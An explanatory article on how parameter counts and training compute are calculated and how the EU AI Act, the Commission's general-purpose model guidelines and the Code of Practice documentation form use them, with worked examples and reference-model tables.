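# Parameter count as a criterion in AI regulation and model documentation

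## What a parameter count measures and how a law can use it

The parameter count of an AI model is the number of values it learns in training. Engineers use it as shorthand for a model's size, as in "a 65-billion-parameter model", and lawmakers have adopted it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, mentions parameter count in a passage on which models qualify as general-purpose, in its documentation rules and in its criteria for the upper risk tier. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, included a minimum number of parameters in a definition. Most legislators have preferred to measure training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A short formula links the two quantities, and much of the choice between them depends on what that formula leaves open.

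### Counting parameters

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, defines parameters in its *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) as the learned numerical values that determine how a model processes inputs and generates outputs. Most are weights, which set how strongly one value inside the network influences the next. Parameters also include biases, which are constants the network adds after the weighting, and any other trainable values.

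The parameters of a very small network are easy to count by hand. Suppose a network estimates the price of a flat from two inputs, floor area and age. The inputs feed three intermediate units, which feed a single output unit. Each intermediate unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a bias, so it has three parameters: two weights and one bias. The three intermediate units therefore have nine parameters. The output unit has three weights and one bias, which brings the total to 13. Training changes the values of the parameters but not their number, which is set by the design, so a developer knows the count before training begins.

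Language models process text or other data in units called tokens, which are often parts of words. In the USCC's example, "unbelievable" may break into "un", "believe" and "able". Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), a paper on a family of open models, gives the parameter count as a few lines of code. If d is the width of the model (how many numbers represent one token), the attention part of a layer has 4(d² + d) parameters and the feed-forward part has 8d² + 5d. The squared terms are weights and the rest are biases. At a width of 4,096, the weights outnumber the biases by more than 5,000 to one.

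An exercise in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, extends this to a model of realistic size, with 64 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Its feed-forward design is slightly different, and each layer has about 16d² parameters, or 268 million. The 64 layers have 17.2 billion parameters in total. Two tables, one that turns tokens into numbers and one that turns numbers back into tokens, add 262 million, for a total of about 17.4 billion (the textbook rounds its inputs and gets 16 billion).

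Not all researchers count those tables. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues left them out because this made the trends they were studying cleaner. The later Chinchilla study counted all parameters, according to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). The choice changes the 17-billion-parameter model's total by 1.5%, but it matters much more for small models. In the experiments of *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026), which used a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens, the vocabulary tables made up between 15% and 67% of all parameters.

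A parameter count most directly measures how much storage a model needs. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 65 billion parameters takes up about 130 gigabytes, according to *Scaling*, a University of Washington lecture (Farhadi and Pratt, 2026). Training the same model takes roughly a terabyte of memory because the computer also has to store how each parameter is changing.

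### From parameters to training compute

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Article 3 of the AI Act formally defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving such numbers. FLOP here is a count, but chip makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, which is a speed. Training compute is the number of these operations used to train a model.

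If a model uses all of its parameters on every token, its training compute can be estimated from two numbers, and the small network above is enough to explain the estimate.

In the forward pass, the network turns its inputs into a prediction. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the flat-price network's nine weights require 18 operations. This doesn't count the simple function that usually follows each unit. In a large model nearly all parameters are weights, so two operations per parameter is a good approximation.

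In the backward pass, the computer compares the prediction with the right answer and traces the error back through the network. For each weight, it calculates how the error would change if the weight changed, which shows how to adjust the weight. It also calculates how the error would change if the value entering the weight changed, which it uses to work out the adjustments for the preceding layer. Each calculation takes about one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes about four operations per parameter.

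Two forward and four backward make six operations per parameter per token. With P for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and C for training compute, the result is

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Farhadi and Pratt derive the factor of six in 6PD by counting the operations for one weight, and *How To Scale Your Model* derives it from matrix multiplication. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* splits the total into 2PD for the forward pass and 4PD for the backward pass. D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a model whose developer ran 61 billion tokens through it 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

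The formula omits the operations that attention uses to compare tokens with one another, because these comparisons involve no parameters. Their share of the work grows with the length of text that the model handles at once. By the textbook's estimate, they equal all the other work when the text is eight times as long, in tokens, as the model is wide, or about 33,000 tokens for a width of 4,096. Kaplan and colleagues therefore applied the approximation to models whose width is well above one twelfth of the text length. The Commission cites their paper and restates this condition in a footnote, but with the number of parameters in place of the width, which looks like a mistake. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the footnote requires only that a model have significantly more than about 10,700 parameters, and any language model in commercial use has vastly more. Requiring a *width* significantly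 above 10,700 would be much stricter, and would exclude the 17-billion-parameter model above. The error from omitting the comparisons is small for models trained mostly on shorter texts, and the Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30%.

Farhadi and Pratt work the formula through for Llama, a language model that Meta released in 2023. It has 65.2 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens:

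6 × 65.2 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.48 × 10²³ FLOP

256 Nvidia A100 chips would finish the training in about two months at the speed the lecturers assume for each chip. The actual training took 2.7 times as many chip-hours.

A parameter count alone does not determine training compute, because the number of training tokens, D, can vary freely. A model with 30 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens needs the same compute as one with 60 billion parameters and half a trillion tokens. The Commission's guidelines estimate the compute of eight real but unnamed models. One has 1.54 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, for about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Another has a tenth more parameters (1.7 billion) but used more than twice the compute, 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. A smaller model can also use more compute than a larger one. A model with 3.8 billion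 parameters used 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters used 1.3 × 10²³ because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

The list also has two models with one billion parameters each, an image generator at 10²³ FLOP and a language model at 6.5 × 10²³. Their equal size would make them the clearest example, but the second figure is doubtful. The Commission derived it from chip-hours by assuming that the chips ran at half their peak speed. If the formula holds for this model, 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP implies about 108 trillion training tokens, three times the largest number given for any other model on the list, so the true compute was probably lower.

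### Dense and sparse models

A dense model, such as the flat-price network or Llama, uses all its parameters for every token it processes. A sparse model, or mixture-of-experts, sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. In a typical design, each layer has several feed-forward parts instead of one, and a small routing component picks, say, two of them for each token. Some models have many more experts; according to the USCC, Alibaba went from 128 in one version of Qwen to 512 in Qwen 3.5.

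Sparse models therefore have two parameter counts. Total parameters are all the parameters stored in the model, and active parameters are those used to process one token. If the 17-billion-parameter model above had eight feed-forward parts per layer and used two for each token, it would have about 108 billion total parameters and about 30 billion active ones. In a dense model the two counts are the same. The Commission offers C ≈ 6 · P · D only for dense models, with P as the total. Which count a law should use for a sparse model is a separate dispute.

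### Three uses in a legal text

The EU examples come from parts of the AI Act that differ in legal force. An article is a binding provision in the body of the law. A recital is a numbered paragraph in the preamble. Recitals are not legally binding but indicate the legislators' intent, as the law firm Orrick explains in *The EU AI Act* (2024). An annex is a list or technical text at the end of the law, and it takes effect through the article that refers to it.

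A law can use a parameter count as part of a definition. Executive Order 14110, the revoked US order, regulated "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general models that could threaten security. The US telecommunications agency, NTIA, reproduces the definition in its *Glossary*. Such a model had to contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", be trained on broad data, be applicable in a wide range of contexts, and either perform well at seriously dangerous tasks or be easy to modify so that it would. Having enough parameters was therefore necessary but not sufficient. NTIA noted that AI researchers use "foundation model" without any such minimum. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model without a parameter count, as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act mentions a figure of one billion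 parameters only in a recital.

The number of parameters can also be one factor in an official's judgement. The Commission can place a model in the Act's upper tier, for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, even if the model's training compute is below the level that triggers a presumption. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must take into account. The number of parameters comes first, followed by the quality or size of the data set and the amount of training compute. The annex sets no parameter threshold, so the count alone does not determine whether a model belongs in the tier.

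A law can also simply require companies to report the parameter count. Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that a provider (the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name) must keep for the authorities. Annex XII lists the information owed to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. Both lists include "the architecture and number of parameters". The duty to report the number is the same whether a model has two billion parameters or two trillion.

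These differences affect how precise a text needs to be. If a definition has a sharp cut-off, including or excluding the vocabulary tables could determine whether a small model falls under the law. A rough figure is enough for an official who weighs several factors. A reported number mainly has to be comparable with those from other providers.

### The count and the weights

Laws use the word "parameters" to mean either the number of values in a model or the values themselves. Executive Order 14110 used both senses. Its "tens of billions of parameters" was a count, but it also defined model weights as "numerical parameters within an AI model", meaning the learned values, which someone can copy, publish or steal. The Commission's guidelines use the second sense when they treat the "exfiltration of model parameters" as a serious cybersecurity breach. A thief who obtained the weights would have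 the core of the model, while knowing only that it has 70 billion parameters would be of almost no use.

The distinction between a model's parameter count and its parameter values matters for the AI Act's open-source exemption. Article 53 exempts some providers from keeping the technical documentation in Annex XI and from giving downstream providers the information in Annex XII. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its "parameters, including the weights", along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. Publishing only the parameter count does not meet this condition, because the Act requires the values.

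Some open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, will fall outside the exemption because of their licences. In the Commission's reading, a licence does not qualify if it restricts the model to research or non-commercial use, or if it requires a further licence once the number of users passes a threshold. A provider also loses the exemption if it charges for access to the model. Providers that qualify must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption is not available for models with systemic risk.

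Article 53 does not require an exempt provider to document the number of parameters, but anyone who downloads the model can count them because the weights are public.

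## The EU's one-billion-parameter guide and its conversion into training compute

Recital 98 of the AI Act uses one billion parameters as a guide to which models count as general-purpose. This classification determines whether the Act's documentation and copyright duties apply to a model's provider. In July 2025 the European Commission, which alone enforces these rules, converted the figure into a training compute threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The two measures give different classifications for two of the eight models that the Commission used as reference points.

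### Recital 98 and the definition in Article 3

Under Recital 98, the number of parameters could be one factor, among others, in determining how general a model is. As a rule of thumb, a model with "at least a billion of parameters" that was trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale" should count as significantly general and as competent at a wide range of tasks. In self-supervision, the right answers come from the data itself, so nobody has to label it by hand. For example, a language model predicts the next token of an existing text, and the computer compares the prediction with the actual token.

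The rule sets conditions on size, data and training method, but gives a number only for size. In April 2025, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, consulted the public on a draft of the guidelines. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* notes that the recital does not specify what counts as "a large amount of data". The rule treats large models as general-purpose, but a smaller model, such as one with 900 million parameters, could still be general-purpose on other evidence.

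Recitals are not binding, so the rule of thumb cannot settle a case by itself. The binding definition is in Article 3(63). It requires a model to show significant generality, perform a wide range of tasks competently, and be able to become part of many different downstream systems or applications, regardless of how the company places it on the market. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. It mentions self-supervision at scale only as one way of training such a model.

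The recital repeats the definition's two central conditions, generality and competence at many tasks, almost word for word. It is best read as a quick way to judge whether a model meets them. In a dispute with the Commission over a model with two billion parameters, the provider could concede the number and still win by showing that the model does only one thing, because the article's test is generality, not size. The Commission could likewise classify a model with 500 million parameters as general-purpose if it performed enough different tasks well. In either case, the parameter count would be evidence of the kind of model the legislators had in mind, and the Court of Justice of the European Union would have the final say on the definition.

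### From one billion parameters to 10²³ FLOP

Many companies have to work out whether they are providers of general-purpose models, but Article 3(63) gives them factors to consider and nothing they can easily check. The Commission considered it unfeasible to list every capability such a model must have. The AI Office had also rejected benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) as still too immature for the purpose, but the Commission's final guidelines leave open the option of using them later.

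The Commission chose training compute instead, partly because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of data in one figure. Paragraph 17 of the guidelines contains what the Commission calls an indicative criterion. A model should count as general-purpose if

- its training compute is greater than 10²³ FLOP, and
- it can generate language, as text or audio, or can generate images or video from text.

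According to paragraph 18, 10²³ FLOP is roughly what developers typically use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The formula C ≈ 6 · P · D, which the Commission offers for dense models, shows how much data that is:

D ≈ 10²³ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.67 × 10¹³

For a model with exactly one billion parameters, the Commission's threshold implies that "a large amount of data" is about 17 trillion tokens. The required amount falls as the model grows. A model with two billion parameters reaches the threshold at about 8.3 trillion tokens, one with 10 billion at 1.7 trillion, and one with 70 billion at 240 billion. There is no longer a minimum size, so a model with 100 million parameters would also reach the threshold if its developer trained it on 167 trillion tokens.

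The conversion also removed the condition on training method. For this criterion, developers count all compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters, whether or not the training is self-supervised. This includes fine-tuning, which adjusts a model after its main training run. It excludes compute used to generate artificial training data, although that compute can count towards the separate 10²⁵ FLOP threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk.

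The Commission replaced the condition on training method with one on what the model produces. It reasons that a model that generates language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of capabilities. Models that turn text into images or video usually have a narrower range, but the Commission includes them because they can produce many kinds of visual content. This idea comes from recital 99, which gives large generative models as a typical example of a general-purpose model. The new condition corrects a weakness in recital 98. Read literally, that recital would count a weather model with two billion parameters and enough self-supervised training as general, even though it can only forecast the weather.

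### Exceptions in both directions

The criterion is a starting point for classification. Paragraph 20 says that a model may "exceptionally" meet it without being general-purpose, if the model lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks, and that a model with significant generality and that range of abilities may exceptionally be general-purpose without meeting it. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule".

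The guidelines have one example of a model inside the definition, a language model with 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute and a broad range of text as its training data. They have nine examples of models outside it. In six of these the Commission finds that the model meets the criterion but performs only a narrow set of tasks:

- transcribing speech
- reading text aloud
- increasing the resolution of images
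- filling in missing parts of images
- generating music from text prompts that include lyrics
- generating sound effects

The sound-effects model can also produce speech, but its speech becomes inconsistent within a short conversation. In the other three examples, the criterion and the outcome agree. One is a language model trained with only 10²² FLOP that has a narrow range of abilities. The other two are a model for chess or video games and a model of weather or physical systems. Both were trained with 10²⁴ FLOP but do not produce the kind of output the criterion requires.

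The two image-editing examples don't fit the Commission's criterion. Paragraph 17 covers models that generate images from text, but a model that sharpens or repairs a picture starts from the picture. The Commission treats both as meeting the criterion because they "can generate images", which was the test in the consultation draft and was probably carried over from it. The mismatch doesn't affect the outcome, since both models are too narrow to be general-purpose.

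None of the examples shows a model below 10²³ FLOP that is still general-purpose. One plausible candidate is a small model trained on the outputs of a much larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model can acquire some of the larger one's abilities, but the compute used to train the larger model does not count towards its total. Such a model could be well under the threshold and still meet the definition in Article 3(63). The Commission says that every case needs its own assessment, so a low compute figure does not guarantee that a model is outside the rules.

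### The earlier threshold of 10²²

The AI Office consulted the public from 22 April to 22 May 2025 on a draft that set a threshold ten times lower, at 10²² FLOP, for models that could generate text or images. Under the draft, officials would presume that a model above the threshold was general-purpose and that one below it was not, unless someone produced evidence to the contrary.

The draft figure was based on four unnamed reference models. Three were language models with 1 billion parameters (trained with 3 × 10²¹ FLOP), 1.1 billion (2 × 10²² FLOP) and 3.8 billion (7.5 × 10²² FLOP). The fourth was an image generator with 1 billion parameters (1.2 × 10²³ FLOP). Training compute varied by a factor of 40 among the three models with about a billion parameters, so any single compute figure for a model of that size would depend heavily on which models the AI Office picked.

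In footnote 4 of the July guidelines, the Commission explains why it raised the threshold. Several of the earlier reference models had been trained with less than 10²³ FLOP, and the Commission says these came from non-commercial developers, such as academic groups and research non-profits, who trained them only for research. It therefore considered them unrepresentative of the models that the Act should cover. It removed the two models trained with the least compute and added six others, all above 10²³ FLOP. The explanation is not quite complete, because three of the four original models were below that level and one of these, with 3.8 billion parameters, is still on the list.

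The reason has some support in the Act, since Article 3(63) excludes models that developers use only for research before marketing them. But that exclusion ends when a model reaches the market, and the Commission counts making a model available for download as placing it on the market. A model's capabilities also do not depend on whether a university or a company trained it. The draft's 1.1-billion-parameter model was trained on three trillion tokens, a large amount of data in any ordinary sense, and recital 98 does not restrict the rule of thumb to commercial developers. Footnote 4 explains why the sample of models changed, but it is less convincing as a reason for reading "a large amount of data" as 17 trillion tokens when the draft threshold had implied 1.7 trillion. Paragraph 20 limits the practical harm, because it still allows the Commission to classify a capable model below the threshold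 as general-purpose.

The law firm Freshfields concluded that fewer models would qualify than companies had expected from the draft. Many models still qualified. The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a news report on the July guidelines.

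The Commission also dropped the word "presume" for this threshold. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, an analysis by another law firm, Bird & Bird, still describes the final criterion as a rebuttable presumption. The difference may be small in practice. The guidelines treat departures from the criterion as exceptional, so the provider of a large language model would need a good argument to avoid classification under either version.

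Two changes in the examples could matter more to companies that make code or speech models. The draft included a model trained only on computer code, and suggested that its provider might rebut the presumption because coding is a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines omit this example and define text to include code. A speech model fell outside the draft's presumption and could qualify only if benchmarks showed that it was as capable as a text model. The final criterion covers language in audio form directly.

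### The eight reference models

Annex A.3 of the guidelines lists the models behind the new threshold. The Commission describes them as widely used, with approximately one billion parameters, but does not name them. For six language models it uses the formula C ≈ 6 · P · D. For the other two it works from the hardware, with a second formula:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds for which they ran, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed which the chips actually achieved. The image generator, model B, took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP per second. With the Commission's assumption that the chips ran at half their peak speed, the sum is

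200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP

The draft has 1.2 × 10²³ for the same model because the AI Office had assumed 56% of peak speed.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute in the July 2025 guidelines (FLOP) | Compute recalculated (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | 7.52 × 10²² | 868 |
| B (images) | 1 billion | not given | 10²³ | 1.08 × 10²³ | – |
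| C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.30 × 10²³ | 60,000 |
| D | 1.54 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.66 × 10²³ | 11,700 |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | 3.67 × 10²³ | 21,200 |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ | 1.80 × 10²³ | 4,800 |
| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.56 × 10²³ | 3,850 |
| H | 1 billion | not given | 6.5 × 10²³ | 6.59 × 10²³ | – |

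The Commission's arithmetic is right apart from rounding. It truncated the figures for models D, G and H when it should have rounded them up. The figure for model H follows from the 370,000 chip-hours in the model's documentation, although the true compute was probably lower.

"Approximately one billion parameters" loosely describes a list of models that range from 0.6 billion to 3.8 billion parameters. A fairer test of the threshold is to calculate the compute needed to train a model with exactly one billion parameters on each of the six known token counts. The results range from 2.0 × 10²² to 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, with a median of 9 × 10²². The Commission's 10²³ is therefore a reasonable middle value for these models, although the highest result is 11 times the lowest.

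Some of the models are also close to the threshold of 10²³ FLOP, given the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows. Models B and C would fall below it if their figures were too high by that much. Model A would stay just below it, at 9.8 × 10²² FLOP, even if its true compute were 30% higher.

### A larger model below the line and a smaller one above it

Models A and C, with 3.8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, show most clearly what changed when the Commission moved from parameters to compute. Model A's developer used

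3.3 trillion tokens ÷ 3.8 billion parameters ≈ 868 tokens per parameter

and model C's developer used

36 trillion tokens ÷ 0.6 billion parameters = 60,000 tokens per parameter

or 69 times as many. As a result, the smaller model took 1.7 times as much compute to train.

Recital 98 alone would suggest that model A is general-purpose. It has nearly four times the required number of parameters, and 3.3 trillion tokens is plausibly a large amount of data. The guidelines do not describe its training method, but self-supervision is standard for language models. Model C fails the size condition, so the recital gives no reason to treat it as general-purpose, though it doesn't rule that out. The Commission's criterion gives the opposite results, with model A below the threshold and model C above it.

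This reversal comes from the choice of 10²³ FLOP as the threshold as well as from the use of compute. Both models are above the draft threshold of 10²² FLOP, so the AI Office would have presumed both to be general-purpose. The recital and the draft would have differed only on model C.

The outcome also depends on the amount of training data, which a developer can choose after fixing the model's size. Model A would have crossed the threshold with about 4.4 trillion training tokens, a third more than it had, and Model C would have stayed below it with fewer than about 28 trillion.

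The guidelines do not show which model can competently perform more tasks, the question under Article 3(63), because they include no benchmark results for either. There is a case for model C, because extra training can make a small model more capable than its parameter count suggests. There is also a good case for model A, a widely used language model, because a provider would struggle to argue that it can do only a few things. If it performs a wide range of tasks well, it is a general-purpose model under paragraph 20 despite its compute figure.

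Model G shows a different mismatch, in data instead of size. Its developer trained it on the same 61 billion tokens many times. That is less than 2% of the number of tokens on which model A trained, so model G fits the recital's phrase "a large amount of data" less well. Its training compute is still twice model A's, because repeated tokens count in full.

Of the eight models, all but model C meet the recital's test, assuming they were trained on enough data, and all but model A meet the criterion. This close match is expected because the Commission derived its threshold from models of about this size. For much larger models, the two tests will rarely give different results. Llama, with 65.2 billion parameters and 5.48 × 10²³ FLOP, easily passes both.

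### Later versions and the law in 2026

In July 2025 the Commission formally approved the content of draft guidelines. It adopted the final text on 19 November 2025, as shown in the Slovak edition, *Usmernenia Komisie o rozsahu povinností poskytovateľov modelov AI na všeobecné účely* (European Commission, 2025). The threshold is still 10²³ FLOP and the reference models are the same. The explanation for the move from 10²² is now in footnote 5, and the Commission corrected its rounding, so the figures for models D, G and H are now 1.7, 1.6 and 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

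The Commission's publication page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the date 18 July 2025 and lists no later revision. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), published on 1 August 2025, compares the guidelines with the consultation draft and gives the same date. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law-firm update of 30 July 2026, could suggest a more recent revision because it dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and to 28 April 2026 in another. The first date is almost certainly a slip for 2025. The Commission's page does not mention the second date, under which Mayer Brown describes guidelines with the same threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

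The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, changed the AI Act in July 2026, but none of the changes that Mayer Brown lists affects the definition of a general-purpose model. They mainly concern deadlines and rules for high-risk AI systems, the watermarking of AI-generated content and a ban on apps that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

The larger change for providers in 2026 was the start of enforcement on 2 August, which Euronews covered in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them in the first year. It can now fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

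The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission has committed to basing its enforcement on them, so the compute figure is more useful than the parameter count to a provider deciding whether the rules apply. The Commission calls 10²³ FLOP typical "as of the time of writing" and can amend the guidelines as training practice changes. It could raise the compute threshold again if developers continue to train small models on more data, but it cannot change the one-billion-parameter guide in recital 98, which is part of a law that the European Parliament and the Council adopted.

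## Reporting parameter counts in EU technical documentation

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document how many parameters their models have. Under the standard EU form, providers give the exact number only to the AI Office, and only on request. National regulators and downstream providers receive a size range, and the public has no right to either the number or the range.

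### Article 53 and its two annexes

Point (a) of Article 53(1) requires a provider to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and hand it over when the AI Office or a national competent authority (a member state's regulator for the Act) requests it. Point (b) requires the provider to make available the information downstream providers need to have a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations under the Act. The open-source exemption covers both duties.

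*Annex XI* sets the minimum content for the authorities. "The architecture and number of parameters" is an entry in a general description of the model, next to its intended tasks, release date and licence. A more detailed part covers how the provider made the model:

- the computing resources used for training, such as the number of FLOP, and the training time
- energy consumption, which the provider may estimate from the computing resources if it is unknown
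- the data for training, testing and validation, including its type, origin and quantity, and how the provider selected and cleaned it
- the design of the model and the training process, with the reasons for the main choices

Providers of models with systemic risk must add their evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

The general list applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so the provider of a small model can write less. The annex does not define size or specify how much less is acceptable. Parameter count is the obvious measure of size, so it could affect how much detail the AI Office expects in the other entries.

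Annex XII, which covers downstream providers, has the same entry word for word in the European Commission's published text. The only other quantity it requires is the maximum size of the model's inputs and outputs. It leaves out training compute, training time, energy and the quantity of data. Without the quantity of data, D, a downstream provider cannot use C ≈ 6 · P · D to estimate training compute from the Annex XII information.

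Neither annex explains how to count parameters. Article 53(5) allows the Commission to adopt detailed rules on measurement and mentions compute and energy in particular. Parameters are much easier to count than energy is to measure, but a provider still has to decide whether to include the vocabulary tables.

### The Model Documentation Form

Most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted to help providers comply with the Act. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) added a standard form, which stayed in the final version that July. Companies that sign the code's transparency chapter commit to documenting everything listed on the form, but they may use their own format.

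Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that its documentation is adequate. Meta is not on the list. Companies that have not signed must still provide the information listed in Annexes XI and XII.

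The *Model Documentation Form* has a field for "total model size", where the provider enters the total number of parameters to at least two significant figures. The form's example is 7.3 × 10¹⁰, or 73 billion. Rounding to two figures changes a number by at most 5%. For many large models, the rounded number is the same whether or not the provider counts the vocabulary tables. The 17-billion-parameter textbook model, for example, has the entry 1.7 × 10¹⁰ either way. For small models, the entry would still depend on whether the provider counts these tables, though "total number of parameters" most naturally includes them.

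Below the exact number, the provider ticks one of eight bands. The storage figures in this table assume two bytes per parameter.

| Band on the form | Number of parameters | Storage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–500M | up to 500 million | up to 1 GB |
| 500M–5B | 500 million to 5 billion | 1–10 GB |
| 5B–15B | 5 to 15 billion | 10–30 GB |
| 15B–50B | 15 to 50 billion | 30–100 GB |
| 50B–100B | 50 to 100 billion | 100–200 GB |
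| 100B–500B | 100 to 500 billion | 200 GB–1 TB |
| 500B–1T | 500 billion to 1 trillion | 1–2 TB |
| >1T | more than 1 trillion | more than 2 TB |

The bands do not line up with the other uses of parameter count in EU law. Recital 98's guide figure of one billion parameters falls inside the second band, so a reader who sees only that band cannot tell whether a model has more or fewer than one billion. All eight of the Commission's reference models are also in the second band. Models with 1.1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters would both be reported in the top band.

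### Exact figures for the AI Office and ranges for everyone else

Tick-boxes beside each field show who is meant to receive the information. Only the AI Office gets the exact parameter count, while national authorities and downstream providers get the band it falls in. For several other fields, national authorities also get less precise information, and downstream providers get none.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
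|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | at least two significant figures | size band | size band |
| Training compute | at least two significant figures | order of magnitude | none |
| Quantity of data | at least two significant figures | at least one significant figure | none |
| Training time | days elapsed and chip-days | one of four ranges, from under a month to over six months | none |
| Energy used in training | at least two significant figures | at least two significant figures | none |
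| Compute for a sample task | at least two significant figures | at least two significant figures | none |

A band may not satisfy Annex XII, which requires "the number of parameters" as a minimum. A provider could reasonably argue that it does, because Article 53(1)(b) protects trade secrets and the Commission and the AI Board (a body of member-state representatives) have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. But the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and a downstream provider that wanted the exact number could cite the plain wording of the annex.

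The text gives national authorities an even stronger case for receiving the exact parameter count. Annex XI also requires the number, and Article 53(1)(a) names these authorities as recipients alongside the AI Office, with no proviso protecting trade secrets. In practice, an authority that needed the exact figure could ask the AI Office to request it.

A provider that has not signed the code has no equivalent approval to report parameter counts in bands. It could argue that bands are adequate for all providers if they are adequate for signatories, but it would have to make that argument to the Commission itself.

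### No field for active parameters

The form has no field for a sparse model's active parameters. A provider could mention them in the general description of the architecture, which has a recommended length of 20 words, or in the 100-word field on design, but neither field requires it.

The closest substitute is the field for the compute used in inference, which means running the finished model. The provider reports the FLOP needed for a task of its choice and describes the task, for example generating 100,000 tokens. A forward pass takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so the AI Office can work backwards:

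active parameters ≈ FLOP for the task ÷ (2 × number of tokens)

The earlier hypothetical model, with 108 billion total parameters and 30 billion active ones, would use about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to generate 100,000 tokens. Dividing that figure by 200,000 gives the active parameter count. This estimate leaves out the computation used to compare tokens in attention, and it works only if the provider states how many tokens the task involved. Downstream providers can't make the estimate because they don't receive this field.

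The Commission could add active parameters to both annexes without new legislation. Article 53(6) lets it amend them to keep up with technological developments by adopting a delegated act, a rule made under powers granted in a law.

### The entries for an open-weight model

Apertus is a family of open-weight language models from Switzerland, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The page for the larger version, swiss-ai's *Apertus-70B-2509*, has enough information to complete most of the numerical fields. It describes the model as a decoder-only transformer (the usual design for models that generate text) that the developers trained on 15 trillion tokens with 4,096 Nvidia GH200 chips. The model is dense, so its training compute is

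6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The entries on the form would be as follows.

| Field | For the AI Office | For national authorities | For downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | decoder-only transformer | decoder-only transformer | decoder-only transformer |
| Total parameters | 7.0 × 10¹⁰ | 50B–100B | 50B–100B |
| Training data | 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens | 2 × 10¹³ tokens | none |
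| Training compute | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | none |
| Compute to generate 100,000 tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | none |

The token and compute figures cover the main training run but not the later fine-tuning. The developers would also have to check the exact count, because "70B" in a model's name is often rounded. Training time and energy are missing, since the page gives the number of chips but not how long they ran.

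The compute entry for national authorities is ambiguous because the form specifies only an "order of magnitude". A provider could report 6.3 × 10²⁴ as 10²⁴, by keeping the exponent, or as 10²⁵, by rounding to the nearest power of ten. The rounded figure would equal the threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk, although the model's actual compute is 37% below it.

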